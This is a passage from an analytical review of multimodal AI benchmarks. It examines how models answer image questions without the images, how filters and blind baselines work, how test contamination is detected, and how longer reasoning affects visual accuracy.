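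How often models produce mirages depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts often do, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own apps than through the API, but that difference disappeared when the message mentioned an attachment.

POPE and CHAIR always supply an image, so they cannot detect whether a model invents visual details when the image is missing. A model could therefore improve on both and still invent a diagnosis when an X-ray fails to upload.

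### How much accuracy remains

The team then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro (university-level questions), Video-MMMU and Video-MME are general, while VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine more widely. Each model answered every question twice with the same prompt, once with the images and once without. The "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. It averaged 70–80% per model and 60–99% per benchmark, with the medical tests towards the top of that range.

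This ratio counts lucky guesses as retained ability. With $B$ as the blind score, $F$ as the full score and $c$ as the score from random guessing, a fairer version is

$$\frac{B-c}{F-c}.$$

On a test with four options, a blind score of 50 and a full score of 70 give a mirage score of $50/70=71\%$. Correcting for chance lowers this to $(50-25)/(70-25)=56\%$. On yes/no questions, which make up the VQA-RAD test, the same scores would also give 71%, but the corrected figure would be zero.

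Asadi and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both figures for three models on three benchmarks. The last column assumes four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the other two.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
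| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

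The mirage scores in the table average 63%, and the corrected scores average 47%, which is still high for models answering without the images. The paper also states that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by images for every model on every benchmark, but two rows contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro scores 32.1% blind on MicroVQA and gains 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scores 37.9% blind and gains 39.9 points.

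Gemini 3 Pro also has the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. It may have declined to answer more often when the images were missing. Either way, its lead over the other two models is hard to attribute to better guessing from text.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers. On the private test set, the fine-tuned model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the original model is unlikely to have been trained on the test questions.

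The result shows that the text of ReXVQA contains strong clues to the answers. Anyone who trains a multimodal model on the public questions could report a large gain in reading X-rays, even if the model learned only those clues.

The comparison with radiologists is weaker evidence about medical skill, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result also doesn't show that the other multimodal models relied on the clues. They scored lower than the text-only model, so they had probably not learned the clues as well.

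### Assuming an image or guessing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model to guess. To test this approach, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three of the benchmarks again without images, but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three than when the model was left to assume an image. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

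The team concludes that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the added sentence also changed the task in other ways. A model told the image is missing may answer more cautiously, and the request for a reason may affect its choice. The comparison also covers only one model. Whichever explanation is right, a benchmark filter that tells models to guess can miss questions they would answer correctly without the image.

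### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing existing benchmarks with a filter called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers the questions without images, and B-Clean removes every question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

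Luck alone would remove many of these questions. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one of them would be right on

$$1-0.75^3=58\%$$

of the questions. B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, so much of what it removed may have needed the image after all. The problem gets worse as more models join the comparison. With ten independent guessers, the filter would remove 94% of the questions. Asking each model several times and removing only the questions it usually gets right would reduce this effect.

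The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 falls from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, including those where the text points to a wrong answer. If a model can't interpret the image and repeats the guess it made without it, it is certain to be wrong, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 can interpret only 15% of microscope images.

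Filtering changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks, but the margins were small. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models not included in the filtering.

### Why a blind score does not measure image use

A person can say that the banana in a photograph is yellow without looking, but may still look when the photograph is there. Likewise, a model may use an image even when it could answer correctly without it. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without images and 70 right with them. Adding the images changed between 20 and 50 answers from wrong to right, depending on how much the two sets of correct answers overlap. The model may also have used the images on questions it got right both times.

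The B-Clean results contain evidence that the models use images. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that all three models failed without images, they scored 67–73% with the images, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that they do not claim models never use images.

A more direct test is to change the image. *EngIntervene* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, tests models with the right images, with no images, and with images from other questions. Five open models scored 31–39% on average without images, and the wrong images lowered their scores by a further 4 to 20 points. This drop suggests that the models were not ignoring the images.

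Hiding part of an image can also show whether a model relies on the right details. On V*, which tests small details in large images, *Pay More Attention To Text In High-Resolution MLLMs* (2026) reports that a model scored 78.5% with the normal images. Accuracy fell to 44.0% when the region selected as relevant to the question was masked, but was 79.8% when random regions were masked.

Models sometimes fail to use the visual information they receive. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) examined pictures that contradict common knowledge. In three models, the contradictory details were still recoverable from the language model's last layer, but the models did not use them in their answers. A blind score could not have identified this failure, which occurs only when a model is given an image.

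*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) looked for signs of the mirage effect inside models that had been given the image. It labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. A simple classifier using the model's internal state told such answers from others with 72% accuracy for a small model and 61% for a larger one, where chance is 50%. Classifiers based on the difference between matched examples did considerably better.

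These results suggest that the models process the two kinds of question differently. They are weaker evidence that the models did not use the image, because an answer that is obvious from the text would get the same label even if the model had used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy. They also suggest that some mirages are answers taken from the text and others are based on an imagined picture, but they leave this for later work to establish.

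### MMStar and MMMU-Pro

Well before the Mirage study, benchmark designers had tried to remove questions that don't need images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a test assembled from six older benchmarks. The team first gave eight language models 22,401 questions without the images and dropped any question that more than two models answered correctly. People then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. The best of 22 language models scored 26.4% on the finished test, compared with 24.6% for random guessing.

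The paper also defines two measures that use a third score, $T$, from the original language model before any training with images:

$$\text{multi-modal gain}=F-B,\qquad \text{multi-modal leakage}=\max(0,\,B-T).$$

Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without them, while its original language model scored 25.7%. Training with images had raised its score by 19 points, nearly all of which it kept when the images were removed. The model could use images, since it scored 69.2% on MMBench with them and 20.5% without, but its MMMU score barely depended on them.

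Test questions may have entered the training data, as the name "leakage" suggests. The model could also have learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected format, or to stop refusing questions about missing pictures. The measure cannot separate these causes.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) repaired MMMU in a similar way. It removed questions that at least three of four language models usually got right in ten attempts without the images. It then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photograph. Scores were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU.

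GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. Some of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o could answer 53% of the questions and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 58% with ten, which would explain about two-thirds of the 10.7-point drop. The rest may come from more plausible wrong answers, or from losing the hints in a short list of options.

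Such filters also become less effective over time. MMMU-Pro's designers filtered the questions using language models from 2024. Two years later, Asadi and colleagues measured scores of 45–50% on the four-option version without the images. Newer models contain more knowledge, and some may have been trained on the questions.

### The MMGist audit

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report the broadest check so far in *MMGist*. They searched 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, HallusionBench and AI2D (a test of science diagrams), for ones that don't need the image, are too easy to distinguish between models, or have faulty answers or scoring.

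Five smaller commercial and open models first answered every question eight times without images. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, the highest of any benchmark, and 51.2% on MMMU. In the MM-RLHF results, LLaVA-OV-7B scored about 81% on AI2D, so a text-only model could achieve much of that score. Yuan and colleagues then removed the 9,465 questions (41% of the total) for which accuracy without images was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions.

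Next, 12 models answered with the images. On 49.7% of all the original questions, their average accuracy was above 90%. Yuan and colleagues call these questions saturated. Removing the saturated questions that had passed the first filter left 8,831. Finally, rules flagged suspicious questions, five models judged them, and human experts made the final decision. The experts confirmed problems in 1,569 of the 8,831 questions (18%), including wrong answers, ambiguous wording and scoring rules that reject correct responses. MMGist consists of the 7,262 questions that passed all three filters. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained, compared with 96.0% of those in ZeroBench, a test designed to be extremely hard.

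The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 percentage points, from 62.0% on the original questions to 41.7% on MMGist. Yuan and colleagues see this as a sign that questions answerable from text and saturated questions had inflated scores. But removing easy questions lowers scores even if those questions are valid. If models score 95% on half of a test and 30% on the other half, dropping the easy half reduces the average from 62.5% to 30%. The study doesn't report how much of the fall came from each filter, so we can't tell from the 20.3-point drop how much text clues had raised scores.

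The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets. The top four stayed in the same order, and 21 of the 27 models moved by at most one place. Either set is therefore adequate for telling which of two very different models is better. However, the sets agree partly because they overlap: all the MMGist questions come from the original set and make up 31% of it. The models' scores also range widely, from 40% to 77% on the original questions, which makes a high correlation more likely.

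Comparisons between closely ranked models are less reliable. After the filter removed questions that don't need images, GPT-5 dropped from fifth to eighth place and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. Haiku was one of the five models used to find those questions, so the filter may have removed questions it was particularly good at. However, two of the other four models moved up.

### Training on the test set to find its clues

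A blind test measures how well a model can already answer questions from text alone, but not how well it could learn to. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure what a model could learn before a benchmark is released. The designer splits the test questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and tests it on the fifth. The designer repeats this until each part has been used once as the test, so the model is never tested on questions it was trained on. Any improvement over its original blind score must come from patterns the questions share.

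The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, a text-only model. VSI-Bench covers distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench covers counting and depth in images. Most scores are the average probability that the model gives to the right option.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on other questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
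| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use templates to generate many of their questions, which leaves patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, books are one of the two options in 64 questions about which object is closer to the camera, and they are the correct answer in 60 of them.

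MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to knowledge from the model's earlier training, and their comparison of one model family in three sizes supports this. On MMMU, using a larger language model raised the blind score by more than adding the images did, while on VSI-Bench the blind score stayed flat as the language model grew. A larger language model should therefore improve the MMMU score even if the model's vision stays the same.

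The patterns in VSI-Bench can also make gains from ordinary training misleading. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. They then tested it on VSI-Bench and on a debiased version, from which hand-written rules had removed 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | VSI-Bench, with video | VSI-Bench, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
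|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

On the original test, the model gained 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it, so the gain is weak evidence of better spatial understanding. On the debiased version, the gain was 5.7 points larger with the video than without it, which is better evidence that the model learned from the video itself.

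The fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video rose from 12.4 points to 16.7 on the debiased version. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. The effect was large for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores. Debiasing also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of one kind of direction question and 2% of an easier kind. Brown and colleagues therefore release the debiased version as a separate test, not a replacement. They did not repeat their diagnostic on this version, so it may contain new patterns.

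### Tests that do need the images

Benchmarks can avoid high blind scores. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks and found that only 3.0% could be answered from the text alone. Another 21.2% needed just one of the images, a weakness that an ordinary blind test would miss because it removes all the images at once.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual intuition on which nearly all of the best model's score depends on the photographs and videos. The test has 522 questions, such as whether a seated musician could reach the conductor or why someone has stopped running after a bus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly with the media and 6.6% without them. It answered only four questions correctly in all three attempts without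 the media, and most of its correct answers in those attempts were to questions with two possible answers.

The 6.6% is not directly comparable with the blind scores in the Mirage study. The questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* require a written answer, so random guessing rarely succeeds, and the blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information. Asadi and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions and did not tell the models that the images were missing. Guo and colleagues also tested only one model without images. But the prompt alone cannot explain the 47-point gap, since the model could not have reached 53.6% by guessing at open questions.

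Even when a test requires images, models can misread them. People scored 93.1% on the same questions, almost 40 points more than GPT-6 Astra. Guo and colleagues had another model classify 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, and it attributed 53% of them to misreading something visible in the scene, such as which way a person was facing or whether one object was in front of another.

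## Leaked test questions and re-tests on new ones

A question that depends on its image can still appear in a model's training data along with the image. A blind score may miss such a leak, because a model that has memorised the answer may need the image to recall it. Researchers can also check for leaks by altering the published questions so that a memorised answer no longer helps, or by writing new questions of the same kind.

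### What can leak, and at which stage

Images as well as text can leak from a multimodal benchmark, and the leak can happen at different stages of training. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, distinguish two cases. In unimodal contamination, the question, perhaps with its answer, appears in the text used to train the language model before it processes any images. In cross-modal contamination, the question and its image appear together in the later image-text training data. Neither definition covers images that leak without their questions, such as COCO photographs, which developers train on and POPE uses in its questions.

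The stage at which questions leak matters because a developer who adds vision to an existing language model inherits any benchmark questions in that model's training text. To look for leaks, Song and colleagues gave six language models the questions from MMStar without the images and told them to admit when they did not know. LLaMA2-7B answered 25.6% correctly and the others 3.4% to 13.2%. The team takes this as a sign that the training text included benchmark questions. But this is weak evidence of a leak, because guessing among four options gives about 25%, and a model that often declines to answer will score less.

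Searching the training data for leaked questions would be more direct, but many developers do not publish their data, and a search for exact matches can miss a reworded question or an edited image.

### MM-Detect: shuffled options and reworded captions

Song and colleagues' framework, MM-Detect, needs only a model's answers. For multiple-choice questions, it has three steps:

1. The model answers each question in its published form.
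2. A program shuffles the options so that the right answer gets a different letter, and the model answers again.
3. The tester subtracts the first accuracy from the second. A clear fall suggests that the model had memorised the published order.

A program translates each caption from English to Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. It then hides one noun, verb or adjective in both the original and the new version, and the model, which is also given the image, fills in each missing word. A model that does better on the original wording may have seen it in training. The program picks the hidden words at random, so one can be harder to guess than the other, which adds noise to the comparison.

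To validate the first test, the team retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, added at different points in its training data.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on ScienceQA | Published order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 61.4% | 61.5% | +0.1 |
| Leak early in training | 71.5% | 68.1% | −3.4 |
| Leak midway | 69.4% | 67.3% | −2.1 |
| Leak late in training | 70.2% | 66.9% | −3.3 |

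The leak raised the published score by 9.0 points on average, but shuffling removed only about three points. On the shuffled questions, the contaminated models still beat the clean one by 5.9 points, presumably because they had memorised the words of the answers as well as the letters. A fall in score after shuffling can therefore be a sign of a leak, but it can be much smaller than the leak's effect on the score.

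Song and colleagues then tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on five benchmarks and concluded that contamination was common, especially in proprietary models and on older benchmarks. The clearest case was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy on ScienceQA's training questions fell from 70.3% to 65.0%. The reported share of answers that changed implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On ScienceQA's test questions, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is borderline.

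Most of the other evidence is weaker. The team classes a fall of just 0.2 points on a multiple-choice test as minor leakage, although the standard error is often several times larger. Four of the 72 results reach the level the team calls severe, counting ScienceQA's training and test questions separately. Two of these are on Vintage, a set of artwork captions that the team included as a recent benchmark for comparison.

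MM-Detect can also miss questions that a model is known to have trained on. InternVL2-8B's developers had trained it on ScienceQA, yet shuffling the answer options lowered its accuracy on the training questions by only 0.3 points and raised its accuracy on the test questions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a model may generalise well enough to answer the altered questions, and that a developer can avoid detection by shuffling the options during training.

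### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Shuffling leaves both the image and the content of the right answer unchanged. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change both. In one example, the question is about the speed limit on a road, and the new picture shows a similar road with a sign for 45 instead of 35. Their method has four steps:

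1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random to be the new right answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of the image, altered to fit the new answer.
3. An image generator draws a new picture from this description, guided by the outlines of the original so that the layout stays similar.
4. People discard any picture for which the question no longer has one clear answer.

This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar. A model that repeats a memorised answer will now always be wrong, while a model that uses the image should do about as well as before. The method flags a model as contaminated if its accuracy falls.

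Park and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately trained on the benchmarks, for one to three passes through all the questions. The table shows some of the results on MMStar.

| Model | Original pictures | Changed pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| After one pass | 41.8% | 33.3% | −8.5 |
| After three passes | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
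| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| After one pass | 89.9% | 60.4% | −29.5 |
| After three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The changed questions are easier, partly because the generator often makes the relevant detail larger and clearer, so the clean models improve. The contaminated models do worse than the clean ones on the changed pictures, as expected if they repeat old answers.

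The paper reports hits and misses for each contaminated model but gives no general error rates. The next table shows the number of hits among six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, again on MMStar.

| Detection method | What the tester changes | Versions caught, of six |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic perturbation | The image and the right answer | 6 |
| Multi-modal leakage | Removes the image and compares with a clean model | 5 |
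| CircularEval | Rotates the options and requires a right answer every time | 4 |
| Choice confusion | Replaces wrong options with answers to unrelated questions | 0 |

Semantic perturbation also detected all six contaminated versions of Qwen2-VL-7B. But the 12 contaminated versions are not independent tests, because they come from only four training runs, with a version saved after each pass through the training data. There is even less evidence on false alarms. The method did not flag the two clean models or four others, including GPT-4o, that the team assumed were clean.

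The choice of cut-off also affects the comparison. Choice confusion flags a model only if its accuracy falls, but all six contaminated versions of LLaVA improved, by 1 to 21 points. The clean model improved by 34 points, so choice confusion could have distinguished all six from it if the cut-off had been based on the clean model's result. The advantage of semantic perturbation is that it doesn't need a clean model when contamination is heavy.

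A further experiment controls for difficulty. NaturalBench contains pairs of real photographs for which the same question has different answers. The clean LLaVA model scored 65.6% on the first half of the pairs and 65.9% on the second. After three passes of training on the first half, it scored 98.6% on that half and 53.1% on the second. Since the clean model's scores on the two halves were nearly equal, memorisation probably explains the 45-point gap.

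However, a test can detect that a model has seen the questions even when its score is not inflated. Park and colleagues also mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's normal training data of 665,000 examples and trained for a single pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original questions, slightly below the clean model's 52.1%, so the leak brought no gain. Its accuracy was 1.8 points lower on the changed pictures than on the originals, which counts as a detection but is a difference of eight questions out of 440.

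### MMBench-Live: new questions from recent images

Writing new questions avoids having to guess what a model has memorised. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench, the multiple-choice test of 20 abilities. A language model first summarises what each ability covers and which kinds of picture the original questions use. The system then searches for matching images, mostly uploaded within the past year. Another model checks the first ten results of each search, and if fewer than seven fit the task, the system rewrites the search, making up to three attempts.

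GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash write a question about each image, with an answer and a plan for checking it. Other programs carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating depth or reading text. A language model that cannot see the image works out an answer from their output, and the system keeps the question only if that answer matches the original. This produced 5,900 questions, compared with about 4,000 in the part of MMBench that the team used as a template. Manual checks of samples found that 96% of the answers were correct. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30.

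Although the questions are new, a recently uploaded picture may be old, since people often repost them. One of the published examples is a chart of popular car colours from 2000 to 2015.

Liu and colleagues compared how six models ranked on the old and new versions, but they don't report how much each model's score changed. For overall performance, the rank correlation was 0.83, which with six models is equivalent to three pairs of neighbours swapping places. For individual abilities, the correlation was only 0.43, so a model's strengths on the old test are a poor guide to its strengths on the new one. Memorisation, ordinary noise or small differences in what the new questions test could cause this.

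The team also built a version that uses Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL instead of the GPT models in the first stages, which involve choosing what to look for and collecting the images.

| Model tested | Version built with GPT-5 mini | Version built with Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.2% | 74.3% |
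| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.9% | 70.7% |

The three weaker models keep their order, but Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL swap first and third place. Qwen3-VL comes first on the version that models from its own family helped to build. Two sets of new questions can therefore rank closely matched models differently even when neither set has leaked.

Some of the detailed scores are also surprising. On coarse perception, which covers features such as a picture's topic and style, the 2023 model InstructBLIP scores 92%, while the much newer Qwen3-VL scores 80%. Errors in the answer key or a problem with the format of Qwen3-VL's answers could explain this, so the new test needs its own validation.

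### Harder questions or lost memorisation?

If scores fall on new questions, the model may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. A reference model that cannot have seen the old questions helps to separate the two. Let $O$ and $N$ be a model's scores on the old and new questions, and $O_0$ and $N_0$ those of the reference model. The fall that difficulty does not explain is

$$(O-N)-(O_0-N_0).$$

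If a model's score falls from 80% to 70% on the new questions and the reference model's falls from 75% to 68%, the questions' greater difficulty explains seven points of the first model's ten-point drop and leaves three unexplained. This assumes that the increase in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

Liu and colleagues used a different check, PaCoST, which compares a model's confidence in its answer to a question with its confidence when the question is paraphrased. Greater confidence on the original wording suggests memorisation. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new questions in MMBench-Live. Both differences are statistically significant. Qwen2.5-VL cannot have memorised the new questions, because it came out before GPT-5 mini, which helped write them. About half of the difference on MMBench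 may therefore come from something else, such as awkward paraphrases. The team treats the result only as indirect evidence, because PaCoST is mainly sensitive to memorised text and cannot identify a leaked image.

In the classic re-test, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures used to test image classifiers, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. But they ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on an old test came with more than a point of improvement on the new one.

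The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If years of tuning had overfitted models to the old test set, the newest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the new images, selecting them by how often human annotators had agreed that a picture matched its label. Average accuracy on ImageNet was about 12 points lower than on the original test when the selection most closely matched the original procedure, but about two points higher with the easiest selection. Small differences in how people choose images can therefore account for a large drop.

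The result is reassuring about the reuse of test sets but less so about leaks, because those classifiers learned from fixed training sets, while multimodal models train on large parts of the web, which may include the test questions. Weaker models also lost more accuracy on the new ImageNet images, so a tester who uses an old, weak model as the reference could overestimate the effect of the new questions' difficulty and miss some memorisation.

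### Fuzzing: searching for changes that cause hallucination

In fuzzing, software engineers feed a program many altered inputs to find faults. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 2,170 questions, many from earlier benchmarks. About half concern objects in the image. The rest concern outside knowledge or instructions, such as questions the model should decline to answer, so the paper's definition of hallucination covers more than contradicting the image.

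Changes to the text include irrelevant passages, more complicated grammar and false appeals to experts. Changes to the images include added stickers, altered styles and extra pictures that the model should ignore. The right answer is meant to stay the same. For each type of question, a search program starts with 1,024 combinations of changes and tries each on a few questions. It then keeps choosing the combination $i$ with the highest value of

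$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average hallucination score so far, $n_i$ the number of trials, $t$ the current round and $c$ a constant. The second term favours combinations that the program has rarely tried. After 16 rounds, it tests the three best on all the questions set aside for the search and keeps the one that causes the most hallucination.

Fuzzing raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% and GPT-5.2's from 28.2% to 34.2% (the main results give GPT-5.2's starting rate as 27.7%). GPT-5.2 still had the lower rate, and the gap between the two models hardly changed.

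The increases show that a score on short, tidy questions can overstate how well a model will do in messier use. They are not evidence that the models had memorised the original questions, because the average prompt became about 17 times longer, and a model may do worse with long, distracting prompts even on questions it has never seen. The results also exaggerate how often ordinary variations in wording cause errors, since the search was designed to find the most damaging changes.

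Zhou and colleagues also argue that models with better general scores do not always hallucinate less. Qwen3-VL-8B is stronger than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on standard tests, but it had a higher hallucination rate on the unaltered questions, 32.7% against 29.8%. About two thirds of the extra errors came from the instruction questions, where the newer model more often accepted a false premise or answered a question it should have declined. On questions about objects, the gap was two percentage points. So the evidence for worse visual accuracy is much weaker than the overall rates suggest.

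The automatic scoring adds further uncertainty. It found about 90% of the hallucinations that people identified, but its reported $F_1$ of 0.683 implies that people agreed with only about 55% of its flags. Zhou and colleagues note that long answers are more likely to trigger a false flag, which could put models that give long answers at a disadvantage.

### How large a leak can pass unnoticed

A clean result makes some explanations for a high score much less likely, but how much it rules out depends on the test. For semantic perturbation, a simple model gives an estimate. Suppose a clean model would score $p$ on the original pictures and $q$ on the changed ones. A contaminated model has memorised a random share $s$ of the questions and repeats the old answers, but otherwise behaves like the clean model. Its scores are

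$$O=s+(1-s)p,\qquad N=(1-s)q.$$

The method flags the model only if $N$ is lower than $O$, which requires

$$s>\frac{q-p}{1+q-p}.$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, $q-p$ is 0.315, so a leak would have to cover more than 24% of the questions to be detected. A leak just below that limit would raise the model's score from 38% to about 53% undetected. On RealWorldQA, the clean model gained only 4.3 points from the changed pictures, so the limit is about 4%. A clean result on changed questions is therefore much more informative if those questions are about as hard as the originals, or if the tester has a suitable clean model for comparison.

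With only a few hundred questions, chance can also hide a small leak. But if a sensitive test finds no leak, it is unlikely that the developer trained repeatedly on the whole benchmark or that the model is reciting the answers.

None of these tests rules out that a model was trained on other material from the same source. Altered questions are also unlikely to reveal that a developer picked a version of the model for its benchmark scores, although new questions can.

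New questions protect best against memorised answers, but only for models whose training ended before the questions became public. Once a benchmark is online, later models may train on it, so evidence that one model had not memorised the answers does not apply to its successor.

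## When reasoning scores rise and visual accuracy or safety falls

A large gain in one domain can hide a loss in another, so a results table can mislead even if every score in it is sound. Multimodal reasoning models are a good test case. Developers train them to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, and sometimes after fine-tuning on worked examples. This training raises mathematics scores, but the usual reward does not depend on whether the model read the picture correctly.

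### Longer reasoning and less attention to the image

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. Across five tests of visual perception, including MMHal-Bench, the reasoning models did worse overall than the originals at both sizes. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone declined less than those first fine-tuned on worked examples.

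A shift in attention may explain the loss. The reasoning models gave less weight to the image and more to the instructions, and the image's share of attention fell further as the reasoning got longer. This correlation doesn't show that the shift caused the loss, since a model might need the image less once it has described it.

An intervention in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence. The researchers showed models the image again at four points during reasoning, which raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. They also stopped three models partway through and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first as the models reasoned longer, but on MMStar and HallusionBench it later fell more than two points from its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

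Some reasoning still helps. When Liu and colleagues left the reasoning section empty, their models did worse on both perception and reasoning. Scores on perception tests tended to peak at shorter reasoning lengths than scores on mathematics tests. The best length also depends on the model, since GPT-5 did much better on HallusionBench with more reasoning.

### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

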